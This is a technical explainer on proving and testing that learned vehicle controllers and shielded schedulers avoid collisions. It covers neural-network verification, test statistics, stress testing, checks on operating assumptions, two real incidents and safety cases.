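Of the eight networks, only the two for which the previous advice was "do not climb" or "do not descend" passed. Each check took about 20 minutes. The other six networks failed. In one case, the advice changed from climb to descend, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later. The tool listed every unsafe region in each failed network, from 5,259 regions in one to 49,428 in another. Developers can use such a list to retrain the network or decide where it needs a backup. A less complete check with climbing or descending intruders found failures even in the two networks that had passed.

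Teuber and colleagues also tested an airship controller that performed very well on average but was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because it could not handle some unlikely gusts.

The method needs an envelope already proved safe. If the envelope is stricter than necessary, a safe network can fail verification because it may issue a safe command that the envelope forbids.

### Shielding only the regions without a proof

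A network that fails in some regions may still be safe in the rest, so *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir et al., 2024) runs a shield only where it might be needed.

Researchers trained more than 250 policies to move a simulated robot to a target without hitting obstacles, and kept the best five. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for all of them. In another measurement without a shield, their collision rates were between 0.21% and 0.62%.

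A conventional shield prevented the collisions but increased the computing time by a factor of 31 to 40. It changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, so most of this time went on checking actions that were already safe. Corsi and colleagues reduced the work as follows:

1. A fast sampling program divides the possible inputs into regions and marks each as probably safe or unsafe.
2. A verifier checks every region marked as probably safe. If it finds a counterexample, it marks the region as unsafe.
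3. Another program merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 on average, into fewer and larger ones. The robot can then check quickly whether it is in one of them.
4. During operation, the shield runs only in these merged regions.

Merging can include some safe inputs, so the shield runs more often than necessary, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee. With this method, the shield was active for 29% to 45% of steps, and computing time was 13 to 22 times that of the unshielded policy. Verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy but only had to run once.

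In a second test, a robot navigated using only its own sensors. The method reduced computing time from about 4.5 times that of the unshielded policy to between 1.5 and 3.6 times. However, Corsi and colleagues skipped the verifier in this test to save time, so the unshielded regions were only probably safe.

The method guarantees only the condition it checks. If a vehicle needs distance to brake, the verifier has to prove that each command leaves it in a state from which it can still avoid a collision.

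### How large a network can be

Verifiers can now be used on very large networks, but only for narrow questions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters among its benchmarks. The questions about it concern small changes to a particular picture, affecting anywhere from one pixel to all of them. The competition also still uses the ACAS Xu networks, with 186 questions and a limit of 116 seconds per question.

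A proof of collision-freedom has to cover every state the vehicles could reach, not just those close to one example. Teuber and colleagues note that verifiers can sometimes handle hundreds of thousands of ReLUs when checking only a small neighbourhood of inputs. The largest network that Teuber and colleagues verified over its full input range had 270 ReLUs, which they describe as the frontier for such properties in 2024. The number of inputs and the range of each therefore matter as much as the size of the network.

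One benchmark in the 2026 competition, on the stability of a small drone, comes closer to the closed-loop problem. It uses a second neural network to approximate how the drone moves, so a verifier can treat the controller and the approximation as one large network. The result applies to the approximation, so engineers would also have to bound the difference between it and the real drone.

### When rounding undoes a proof

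Most verifiers prove properties of an ideal network that computes with exact numbers. A real computer rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of operations. In the common 64-bit format, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Different processors and software libraries may add the same numbers in different orders.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tested whether differences between computer set-ups could make a proof wrong. They built image classifiers that behaved normally on some set-ups and gave wrong answers on others. One network was right 98.11% of the time with one number format and 0.11% of the time with another. Every verifier they tested failed to detect the problem in at least two of these networks.

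Szász and colleagues designed the networks to mislead verifiers, so the result does not show that ordinary training produces such large differences. But a small rounding error can change an ordinary network's advice when two options have almost the same score. The result also means that an operator who gets a network from someone else cannot rely only on a proof about its ideal version.

The simplest remedy is to fix the processor, software, number format and order of operations, and have the verifier account for all of them. Bak and Tran's method avoids the verifier's rounding problems because it runs the network instead of bounding its outputs, but the installed computer must still produce the same outputs as the one used for the proof.

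Rounding also affects counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated a property only if a small tolerance was allowed. In principle, one tool could prove a property and another could disprove it, and both answers would count as correct. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required a counterexample to violate the property exactly, in a fixed software version, before it could overturn another tool's proof.

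### From two aircraft to a fleet

All the aircraft proofs above involve one controlled aircraft and one intruder. Clavière and colleagues say their method could include several aircraft, each with its own controller, but left this for future work.

As with shields, each added vehicle multiplies the number of cases. If a third aircraft is within range when the first two collide, it could be in more than 46,000 positions on Bak and Tran's first grid, with 240 headings and 12 speed ranges. That makes over 130 million combinations for each of the original 1,267,200 sets.

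Checking vehicles in pairs would reduce the work. If every pair is safe whatever the other vehicles do, the whole fleet is safe. But a learned policy's response to one vehicle usually depends on the others, and a turn that avoids one aircraft may lead into the path of another. A proof about a pair must therefore cover anything that nearby vehicles might cause the two to do.

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) estimates collision risk for groups of up to seven agents on a grid. It converts the learned policies into decision trees, which are easier to analyse, then adds up the collision probabilities for every pair of agents. For seven agents, the total was 0.41%, close to the 0.38% measured in simulation. This total is a useful limit on the risk, but it does not guarantee collision-freedom, and the calculation for each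 pair relies on a simplified model of the other agents.

Simulations can include far more vehicles. In *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning* (2025), nearly all agents using a learned policy stayed safe in simulations with up to 512 agents, but only about 80% did with 1,024. At a simulated road intersection in *IntNet* (2026), the collision rate rose from 0.0% with two vehicles to 5.2% with ten. A proof that a policy is safe with two vehicles therefore gives little reason to expect it to be safe with many.

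For a scheduler that controls hundreds of trains or robots, a more realistic aim is to prove a narrower property of the neural network. For example, engineers could leave collision-freedom to the interlocking and try to prove that the network never requests a route that conflicts with one already in use at a particular junction. This property is open-loop and involves a limited set of inputs.

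## Working out what collision-free tests show

The proofs about learned policies cover two aircraft or a few robots. For larger systems, the evidence is often a series of tests without a collision. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on the number of tests.

### The rule of three

Suppose a scheduler fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

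(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Surgeons use this "rule of three" for complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for more than 30 cases. At n = 30, it gives an upper bound of 10%, while the exact bound is 9.5%.

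After 1,000 clean encounters at an intersection, the bound is 0.3%. With 10,000 encounters a day, that would still allow 30 failures daily.

The rule also works for distance or time. In the roundabout trial by Xu and colleagues, filtered vehicles drove 115 km without a collision, so the bound is 3/115 = 0.026 collisions per km, or 26 per 1,000 km. A trial this short is weak evidence of safety, so confidence in that filter has to come from its proof.

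The true rate may be far lower than the bound, so the bound is not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such cautious upper bounds in later calculations can give misleading results. For example, an operator who multiplied 26 per 1,000 km by a city's yearly traffic would get an absurdly high forecast.

The trials must also be independent. A thousand simulations of the same timetable with the same delays count as one trial.

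### Why testing cannot reach one failure in a billion hours

It takes 3 billion failure-free hours to support a rate of 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, the stricter limit for integrity level 4. That is about 340 years for 1,000 controllers running continuously. A single failure would raise the bound to 4.7/n and add about 200 years of testing.

Butler and Finelli made this argument about software in general in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ on a 10-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear.

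One possible shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 98% per input after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different argument. Someone who knows only that a system has run for t hours without failing can give only even odds that it will run another t hours without failing. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would therefore require observing a billion failure-free hours first. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

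According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating level 4 software, but recognises that it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that make decisions slowly but engineers can test quickly. Some schedulers may qualify. A dispatcher that decides once a minute makes 180 billion decisions in 3 billion hours. If a computer could simulate each decision in 0.1 seconds, the test would take 570 computer-years, or about seven months on 1,000 machines.

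But a simulated test is only as good as the simulator. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the test equipment reproduces real conditions faithfully and whether the program that judges each result recognises every failure. If the simulator leaves out slippery rails, 180 billion collision-free decisions are no evidence that the scheduler is safe on them.

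### Adding what engineers already know

The rule of three ignores everything except the test. Bayesian methods combine the test with prior evidence, such as a verified design.

The best-known calculation that uses no prior evidence is Kalra and Paddock's for self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, they concluded that showing the cars' reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. American drivers had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars match that rate takes 275 million miles without a fatal event.

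Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, recalculated this figure with prior evidence. Their method asks engineers for their confidence θ that the car meets a stricter goal ε, here a rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. Many probability distributions fit this one statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least support to the claim. In that worst case, the car's true rate is either exactly ε or just above the claimed limit p. After n clean miles, the odds that the claim is true are approximately

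θ/(1 − θ) · e^((p − ε)n).

A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. If the engineers start 90% confident, their odds are 9 to 1, and 69 million clean miles are enough to reach 95%. If they start only 10% confident, they need 476 million, more than the rule of three requires. No amount of clean driving can support a claim stricter than the goal ε.

The saving is too small to help at level 4. With 90% prior confidence in a rate of 10⁻¹¹ per hour, supporting a rate of 10⁻⁹ still takes about 750 million clean hours, or 86 years with 1,000 controllers. With 95% prior confidence, the engineers already believe the claim as strongly as they need to, so the test is unnecessary. As Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993, nearly all the confidence in such a system has to exist before the test, so the claim depends on whether the engineers can justify that prior confidence.

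A shield can supply that justification because it is simpler than the policy and engineers can verify it. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how a system's structure can reduce the calculation to simple arithmetic. Suppose a collision requires the policy to propose an unsafe move and the shield to miss it. If the policy makes such proposals in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters, and engineers are 99% confident that the shield is free of faults, the probability of a collision is at most

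10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per encounter.

Testing 30,000 encounters without an unsafe proposal is enough to support the first number. The multiplication assumes that the reasons for doubting the shield are unrelated to how often the policy errs. It also leaves out collisions caused by failed brakes or by the shield choosing a bad replacement.

### What a clean campaign can hide

An accurately reported test campaign can contain no collisions even when the system is unsafe. Bak and Tran's ACAS Xu simulations with changing altitude averaged 0.07 unsafe runs per batch of 1.5 million, so the probability that a batch contains none is e^(−0.07), or about 93%. Ten batches together would contain none about half the time.

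The rule of three gives a correct upper bound of 2 in a million for one clean batch, since the true rate is about 1 in 21 million. A claim of collision-freedom would still be false, because the true rate is above zero.

The measured rate also depends on the traffic. Suppose a scheduler completes 10,000 simulated days without a collision, and 500 of those days include a serious disruption. The bound is 0.03% for all days but 0.6% for disrupted days. If disruptions become more common, the overall figure no longer applies.

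*Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) gives an invented example in which accident-free driving raises the expected accident rate. Five cars drive 500 miles without an accident under five kinds of driving conditions. These miles slightly lower the estimated accident rate for each condition, but they also show that the most dangerous condition is more common than the assessors had assumed, raising its expected share of driving from 10% to 23%. As a result, the overall expected accident rate rises from about 2.3 to 2.5 per 1,000 miles. A calculation that treats all miles alike would lower it.

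Retraining raises a similar problem, because the old tests concern a different policy. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the old evidence carries over. Suppose version A of a car has driven the 69 million clean miles from their example. If engineers are certain that version B is no less safe, B needs no further miles. If they are 99% confident, it needs 19 million, and if they are 80% confident, it needs about 170 million. The last figure exceeds A's original requirement because the engineers were strongly confident in A's design but are less confident about how B compares with it.

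### Statistical model checking at a Belgian station

Statistical model checking tests a rule in many random simulations and estimates the probability that it holds. Engineers write the rule in a formal logic, with a limit on how long each simulation lasts.

In *Verification of Interlocking Systems Using Statistical Model Checking*, Cappart, Limbrée and colleagues (2016) applied statistical model checking to Braine-l'Alleud, the station where an ordinary model checker had not finished after a day. Each run simulates a busy day with 1,440 trains. The program checks safety rules like those Busard and colleagues wrote for Namêche, and also checks that every route can eventually be set again and that no component stays locked forever.

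The required number of runs is

N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²),

where ε is the margin of error and δ is the probability that the estimate misses by more than that. For a margin of one percentage point and 99% confidence, N is 26,492. At about 15 seconds per run, this takes roughly five days on one processor. A margin ten times narrower needs 100 times as many runs, although many processors can share them.

This formula has to work for any probability, so its bound is looser than necessary when nothing fails. If all 26,492 simulated days were collision-free, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of 0.011% on the daily probability of a collision, or about one day with a collision in 24 years. That is much tighter than one percentage point, but still far from level 4.

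The method was quicker at finding faults. Cappart and colleagues planted six kinds of error in the station's data, one at a time, and 100 simulated days exposed each error. Each set of 100 days took between 18 and 31 minutes.

Counting collisions alone would have missed three of the six errors. When the researchers removed a condition from a route request, no two trains ever shared a section, but points moved under a train on every simulated day. When they added an unnecessary condition for releasing track, nothing unsafe happened, but parts of the station stayed blocked. In their model, trains and sensors never fail, so the test could not expose errors that matter only after a breakdown.

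### Making rare failures more frequent

Random simulation spends most of its time on uneventful traffic. Importance splitting concentrates on the runs that come closest to a failure. Cappart and colleagues divided the path to a collision into three levels:

1. The interlocking sets two conflicting routes at once.
2. Two trains on those routes are one track section apart.
3. The trains collide.

Whenever a run reaches a level, the program saves the run's state and starts new runs from that state. Multiplying the probabilities of moving from each level to the next gives the probability of a collision.

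Splitting and ordinary simulation both found collisions on about 94% of simulated days when the conditions for releasing track contained a planted error. Cappart and colleagues report an average time of 257 seconds for splitting and 1,320 seconds for ordinary simulation. However, the splitting figure is an average over ten experiments of 100 runs each, and the figure for ordinary simulation is for one experiment of 1,000 runs. If each of the ten experiments took 257 seconds, splitting was slower in total. Collisions this common also can't show how well splitting finds rare ones.

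Importance sampling instead makes the causes of failure more common, then corrects for having done so. Suppose two trains conflict only if the second brakes weakly, which happens in 1 run in 10,000, and follows closely, which happens independently in 1 run in 100. An ordinary simulation finds this conflict once in a million runs. If engineers make each condition occur in half the runs, a quarter of the runs end in conflict. Each of these then counts as

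(0.0001/0.5) × (0.01/0.5) = 0.000004

of a conflict, and a quarter of that is the correct answer, one in a million. A thousand runs give this estimate to within about 11%. But the engineers had to know which causes to make more common and how often each occurs in reality. If conflicts also arise from lost radio messages, and the simulation never loses one, the estimate will be too low.

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find the causes of failures. A second program controls disturbances such as delays, sensor errors and the movements of other vehicles. It receives a reward for causing a failure, and a larger one if the disturbances were likely. For example, the reward is larger for a conflict caused by one delay with a probability of 1 in 1,000 than for one that needs three independent delays, each with a probability of 1 in 100, because the second combination is 1,000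 times less likely. This produces a list of plausible failures that engineers can replay and study.

A learned adversary works in a similar way but controls another vehicle and tries to cause a collision. Engineers have to restrict what it may do, because they would learn nothing new from an unrestricted one. As Bak and Tran point out, an intruder that is faster than the aircraft and manoeuvres to hit it can defeat the system. When the system has a shield, the adversary should first stay within the shield's assumptions, where any collision means that the code or the proof is wrong. Engineers can then relax one assumption at a time to see how soon collisions begin.

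Only a search that covers every state of a model, like Bak and Tran's backward search, can show that the model contains no failure. Any other search that finds nothing may have explored only one kind of failure, or its reward may have led it away from the others. The rule of three doesn't apply to such a search, because it didn't draw its runs from normal traffic. Engineers can plant known faults and check whether the search finds them. If it misses several, the fact that it found no other failures is weak evidence that none exist.

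### What tests do better than proofs

A proof applies to a written description of a system, and Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that this description may not match the real product or its surroundings. Better proof techniques do not solve this problem, they wrote. In 2011 they added that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Tests on real equipment can expose several kinds of mismatch between the description and the real system.

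**Wrong models.** Measured stopping distances show whether vehicles brake as the model assumes. A few stops on wet or leaf-covered rails can reveal a false assumption that calculation alone would not.

Testers can find pairs of conflicting routes missing from the conflict table by setting each route in turn and requesting every other route while the first is in use. A site with 190 routes, the largest that Iliasov and colleagues list, needs 35,910 such requests, or about ten hours at one per second. The expected answers must come from the track plan, not from the table.

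**Timing faults.** A shield's proof often assumes that each check finishes before the next command is due. Xu and colleagues timed their filter for 500 steps at each traffic level. With 18 or more vehicles, 95% of checks took less than 14 ms, well within the 100 ms limit, but the assumption must also hold for the other 5%. Even if none of 500 independent steps were late, the true rate of late steps could still be as high as 0.6%, or one every 17 seconds at ten steps per second. Timing tests therefore need far more steps, run on the computer that the operator will install and under its full load.

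**Excessive interventions.** Only running the system shows how often a shield intervenes. Xu and colleagues' filter changed 13.7% of their original policies' actions. After retraining, that share fell to 6.1%, and the number of times a vehicle had to follow its braking plan fell from 3.1 to 0.23 per 1,000 steps.

### A test plan for a shielded scheduler

A test of a shielded scheduler should record departures from the certified set as well as collisions. One filter in Xu and colleagues' comparison had no collisions in 60 runs but left the certified set in 14 of them. The collision count only bounds the probability of a collision at 5% per run, while the departures show that the guarantee lapsed in 23% of runs. Among the filters that left the set without colliding, the planned braking would have broken a required clearance by 1.21 m in the worst case.

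| What to log | When it counts | How to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Collision or conflict | Two vehicles touch, or their occupancies conflict | Stop the test and find the cause |
| Departure from the certified set | The backup plan no longer avoids every conflict | Treat it as a failed run, even if nothing collides |
| Near-conflict | The gap in time or distance falls below a limit set in advance | Compare the margins with the real braking and clearing times |
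| Intervention | The shield changes a command | Record the state, the proposal and the replacement, and look for clusters |
| Use of the backup plan | A vehicle starts its fixed safe manoeuvre | Check whether a milder correction was available |
| Late check | The shield's answer arrives after the command is due | Confirm that the vehicle followed its stored plan |
| Long wait | A vehicle makes no progress for a set time | Check for deadlock or starvation |

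The separate program that checks for conflicts and departures should use positions from the simulator or from independent sensors, not the shield's own estimates.

The tests can then proceed in this order:

1. **Fix the claim.** Write down the versions of the policy, shield and conflict table, the traffic conditions, and the number of runs. Choosing when to stop after seeing the results would invalidate the bound.
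2. **Test the tests.** Plant known errors, such as a missing conflict pair, a braking rate that is too high and a delayed position report. Continue only when the log shows each one.
3. **Sample normal traffic.** Draw independent runs for each condition separately. To support a claim that fewer than 1 run in 1,000 leaves the certified set, each condition needs 3,000 runs without a departure. Five conditions need 15,000.
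4. **Search for failures.** Use adaptive stress testing or a learned adversary, first within the shield's assumptions and then beyond them. Report these runs separately, since they do not measure a rate.
5. **Remove the shield in simulation.** Repeat the sampled runs to find out how often the policy would cause a conflict by itself.
6. **Run the real equipment.** Measure braking, communication and computing times, starting with the shield active and vehicles far apart.
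7. **Restart the count after a change.** If engineers retrain the policy or repair the shield, the earlier clean runs belong to the old version. They can keep the failures they found as a permanent set of tests, but passing those again shows only that the known faults are gone.

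## Checking the assumptions and keeping the guarantee valid in operation

Every proof of collision-freedom shows that no conflict occurs if certain assumptions hold. Engineers have to establish separately that those assumptions hold at a particular site and keep checking them, because brakes wear, radios fail and operators replace software.

### Finding the assumptions in a proof

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use a short proof about a train that has permission to run as far as a point e. The train may brake at any time, but it may accelerate only if

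x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e,

where x is its position, v its speed, A its acceleration, B its braking rate and T the longest time until its next decision. The first three terms give its position at the next decision, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop. If the train can stop before e at the start, it never passes e, even between decisions.

Each symbol stands for something engineers can measure. Suppose a car at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) follows the same rule, accelerates at 2 m/s², brakes at 7 m/s² and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. It may accelerate if e is at least 15.8 m ahead. If the next decision takes 0.5 seconds, the car needs 23.3 m. If decisions arrive on time but the car can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 21.6 m. A shield with the original numbers would let the car accelerate when it is 16 m from e, and in either of these cases the car could run past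 e.

Engineers can check an assumption by writing it as a numerical limit, measuring the worst case before the system enters service, monitoring it in operation and deciding in advance what to do if the assumption fails.

| Assumption | Check before service | Check in operation | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and speed are known to within a stated error | Compare reports with independent measurements, especially where sensors work badly | Compare two kinds of sensor | Widen the vehicle's occupancy to cover the error, or stop the vehicle |
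| Messages arrive within a stated delay | Measure delays with full traffic and a failed radio | Put the time of measurement in every message | The vehicle follows its stored stopping plan |
| Brakes reach the modelled rate | Test loaded vehicles on the worst expected surface | Compare commanded and measured braking | Lower the assumed rate and the speed limit |
| The model covers every user of the space | List people, maintenance vehicles and manually driven vehicles | Use separate detectors to look for anything the shield has no record of | Stop automatic traffic in the area |
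| Code and data match the model | Compare the conflict table with the site plan, and plant errors | Check versions at start-up, and check that the model allows each logged movement | Keep the system from starting, or stop traffic |
| The shield answers before its deadline | Time the hardest cases on the installed computer | Time every answer | The vehicle follows its stored stopping plan |

The alarm has to sound before an assumption of the proof is violated. If the proof assumes braking of at least 5 m/s² and the alarm sounds when available braking has fallen to 4.5 m/s², the proof no longer covers the emergency stop that the alarm triggers. An alarm at 5.5 m/s² leaves time to stop while the guarantee still holds. The stopping plan also has to be stored on the vehicle, because a server cannot send one if the radio has failed.

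### A position report that is half a second old

The BH-CBF filter keeps cars at least 10 cm apart, but it assumes that they exchange their positions without delay. If a car travels at a steady 14 m/s and its latest position report is 0.5 seconds old, the car may be 14 × 0.5 = 7 m ahead of the position the filter uses. If two such cars approach each other, the error in the gap is 14 m. Two cars that appear to be 10 cm apart could already have collided, so the clearance does not guarantee collision-freedom unless the model includes the delay.

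The simplest fix is to treat the car as occupying every position it could have reached since the report. A 5 m car then takes up 12 m of road. This is safe if the delay never exceeds 0.5 seconds and the car hasn't sped up, but it wastes a lot of space.

A filter can recover most of that space by predicting the car's motion from the commands it has already sent. If the car's real acceleration is always within 1 m/s² of the command, then after 0.5 seconds the predicted position is wrong by at most 0.125 m and the predicted speed by at most 0.5 m/s. The extra speed adds about 1 m to the stopping distance. The filter therefore needs about 1.1 m of extra margin instead of 7 m, though 1.1 m is still 11 times the original clearance.

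The prediction depends on two more assumptions. Each report has to show which commands the car carried out, since a command may have been lost. The clocks also have to agree, because an error of 0.1 seconds in the age of a report shifts the car's predicted position by 1.4 m.

Old reports can also corrupt speed estimates. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) study shields that receive only positions and must work out quantities such as speed from past positions. They prove that the last two positions are enough to enforce a limit on acceleration and the last three are enough for a limit on jerk, but that fewer are not enough in general. If a network delivers the same position twice and the shield treats the copies as separate measurements, a car moving at 14 m/s appears to have stopped. Checking the timestamp on each report prevents this error.

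### Tracking every state the system might be in

A shield for a discrete schedule can handle missing information by keeping a list of all the states the system might be in. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, by Carr, Jansen and colleagues, describes how to update the list. For each state on it, the program works out every state that could follow the latest action, then removes those that don't fit the new observation.

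A delay is one kind of missing information. In the earlier grid example, the train can change its speed by one cell per step. Suppose a report that is one step old puts it four cells from an occupied junction, moving at two cells per step. In that state, the shield allows it to brake or hold its speed. If the shield did not record the last command, the train may now be three cells away at speed 1 or two cells away at speed 2, and only braking is safe in both cases. If the shield recorded that the train braked, only the first case is possible, and the train can also safely hold its speed.

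The shield needs an action that is safe in every state on the list, and there may be none even if each state is recoverable on its own. For example, a robot that could be in either of two aisles may have to turn left in the first but right in the second. The shield therefore has to solve the safety game over lists of states, which makes the game much larger. A model with 40 states has about a trillion possible lists, although most of them never occur. Carr and colleagues note that practical methods exist despite this worst case.

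In their experiments, policies that received the list of possible states but had no shield still made unsafe choices. The list contains the states the system might be in now, while the shield also computes what could happen next.

Carr and colleagues also prove how accurate the model has to be. For the shield to prevent conflicts, the model must include every transition that can really happen, but not their probabilities. Including transitions that never happen makes the shield more cautious but not unsafe. If the shield must also preserve the vehicles' ability to reach their destinations, the model has to contain exactly the real transitions. Otherwise, the shield might let a vehicle enter a state whose only way out is a transition that never happens.

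Operators can therefore test the model directly with a program that checks whether the model allows every change of state recorded in the log. Even one change that it doesn't allow, such as a robot rolling two cells after a command to move one, shows that the proof doesn't apply to the real floor. A log without such changes confirms the model only for the situations that have occurred so far.

### Adjusting to the real brakes

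If engineers are unsure how well a vehicle brakes, they can assume the weakest braking they consider possible, but this makes the shield very cautious. Feng and colleagues let the shield start with a cautious estimate and improve that estimate from measurements.

In their example, the train's real acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the command and θ and φ are unknown. θ describes how strongly the train responds, and φ is a constant disturbance. The shield keeps a lower bound θ̲ and an upper bound φ̄, and assumes a braking rate of only

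θ̲B − φ̄.

Suppose a car at 14 m/s has a full braking command of 7 m/s². With θ̲ = 0.7 and φ̄ = 0.4, the guaranteed braking rate is 4.5 m/s², so the shield allows 21.8 m for stopping. If measurements later justify θ̲ = 0.9 and φ̄ = 0.2, the guaranteed rate rises to 6.1 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to 16.1 m. The proof requires that better information never make a state unsafe once the shield has classified it as safe.

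The measurements contain random errors, so the guarantee is probabilistic. Suppose each measurement of braking has a standard error of 0.5 m/s². The average of 100 independent measurements then has a standard error of 0.05 m/s². If the errors are normally distributed, a lower bound set 0.25 m/s² below this average exceeds the true value about once in 3.5 million times. The calculation fails if the sensor always reads too high, because averaging doesn't remove an error shared by all the measurements.

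The example also treats θ and φ as fixed, and the shield replaces a bound only when it finds a tighter one. If the car measures its braking on a dry road and the road then gets wet, the old bound may no longer hold. Feng and colleagues address a similar problem for a train on track whose slope varies. Their shield assumes a limit on how quickly the effect of the slope can change with distance, and loosens its estimate as the train moves away from the last measurement. If the effect can change by at most 0.001 m/s² per metre, an upper bound of 0.2 m/s² becomes 0.3 m/s² after 100 m. Engineers could use the same approach for wet or leaf-covered surfaces only if they could state how quickly grip can fall. Where grip can drop within a few metres, past measurements help little and the shield has to keep its cautious value.

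### Two collisions between automated vehicles

On 16 July 2021, three robots collided on the grid of an Ocado grocery warehouse in Erith, south-east London, and caused a fire. According to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021), the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid and injured nobody. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) reports that about 800 staff left the building before around 100 firefighters arrived. The brigade was still investigating the cause the next day. Ocado's statement attributes the fire to the collision but does not explain why the robots collided, so there is no basis for blaming a learned policy or identifying which assumption failed.

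On 18 March 2019, two trains collided at a crossover near Central station in Hong Kong while the metro operator MTR was testing new signalling overnight on its Tsuen Wan Line. Tsang reported that the crash injured one driver. Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department, EMSD (2019), traced the collision to a programming error in the signalling software.

The system had a primary computer, a secondary one and a third on "warm standby", which received only some of the primary's data. The contractor had limited this data so that a fault in the first two computers would not spread to the third. The third computer had to build the rest itself, including the data that kept two trains off conflicting tracks. After control switched to it during the test, the data for the crossover was missing, and the automatic protection let both trains enter it.

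*18 march 2019 twl mtr crash report*, a blog summary of the operator's inquiry, lists three errors in the 2017 software change. The contractor's documents did not clearly mark the conflict data as excluded from the transfer, so nobody tested that data after a switchover. The third computer failed to rebuild the data properly, and nothing stopped it from taking control without the data. EMSD also found that the contractor had not fully covered the third computer in its risk assessment or simulated the system as thoroughly as it could have before the site tests.

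The failed assumption was that the code matched the design. A shield with a backup computer needs the same check. Before the backup takes control, it should confirm that it has the complete, current conflict table, and keep traffic stopped if it does not. How the system interprets missing entries also matters. The conflict monitor at a road junction treats every unmarked pair of movements as a conflict, so an empty table would block every pair.

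### Building a safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. It connects the proof to the checks on its assumptions. For a shielded scheduler in a warehouse, the main claim might be "no two robots on this floor ever hold conflicting space while shield version 3 is active and conditions 1 to 6 hold". That claim depends on several others:

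| Claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The written rule includes every conflict | An independent comparison with the floor plan | Two robots can touch without breaking the rule |
| The shield enforces the rule in the model | A proof that a separate program has checked | A sequence of allowed moves that leads to a conflict |
| The installed shield behaves like the proved one | Version records, and tests with planted errors | Different answers for the same state |
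| The six conditions hold on this floor | Measurements of position, delay, braking and timing | One logged value outside its limit |
| The system responds safely before a condition fails | Tests that cut radio links and weaken brakes | An alarm that comes too late to stop |

The last column makes the argument easier to challenge. A reviewer who finds a refutation knows which claim has failed and can work out whether the main claim still stands.

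Reviewers also need to understand the shield. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that a shield is often a large table of states and allowed actions, which gives no reasons for its decisions. Their program explains these decisions with small decision trees. In one example, a vehicle is 4 m from an object. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 m. A second allows only braking because the distance is below 5 m. A third shows that if the vehicle kept its speed, the gap would fall to 2 m, and even braking would then lead to a collision within two steps.

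These trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the original shields. They help a reviewer spot a rule that looks wrong, such as a braking distance that is too short. But they come from the same model as the shield, so a mistake in the model would appear in the trees as well.

### What AI assurance guidance asks for

Aviation has the most detailed guidance under development. In its framework for trustworthy AI, the European regulator EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably within a declared operational domain, meaning the conditions it is designed for. This evidence includes:

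- written requirements, with verification and tests against them
- tests of robustness, and monitoring of performance in use
- control over which version is installed
- checks on how developers collected, selected and labelled the data, and whether it represents real conditions
- a clear link to the safety assessment of the aviation system as a whole

The declared domain should match the assumptions of any proof. If the domain includes heavy rain but the proof assumes dry braking distances, the guarantee covers only part of the permitted use. Developers who train a scheduler in simulation would also have to show that the simulated delays and breakdowns represent real ones.

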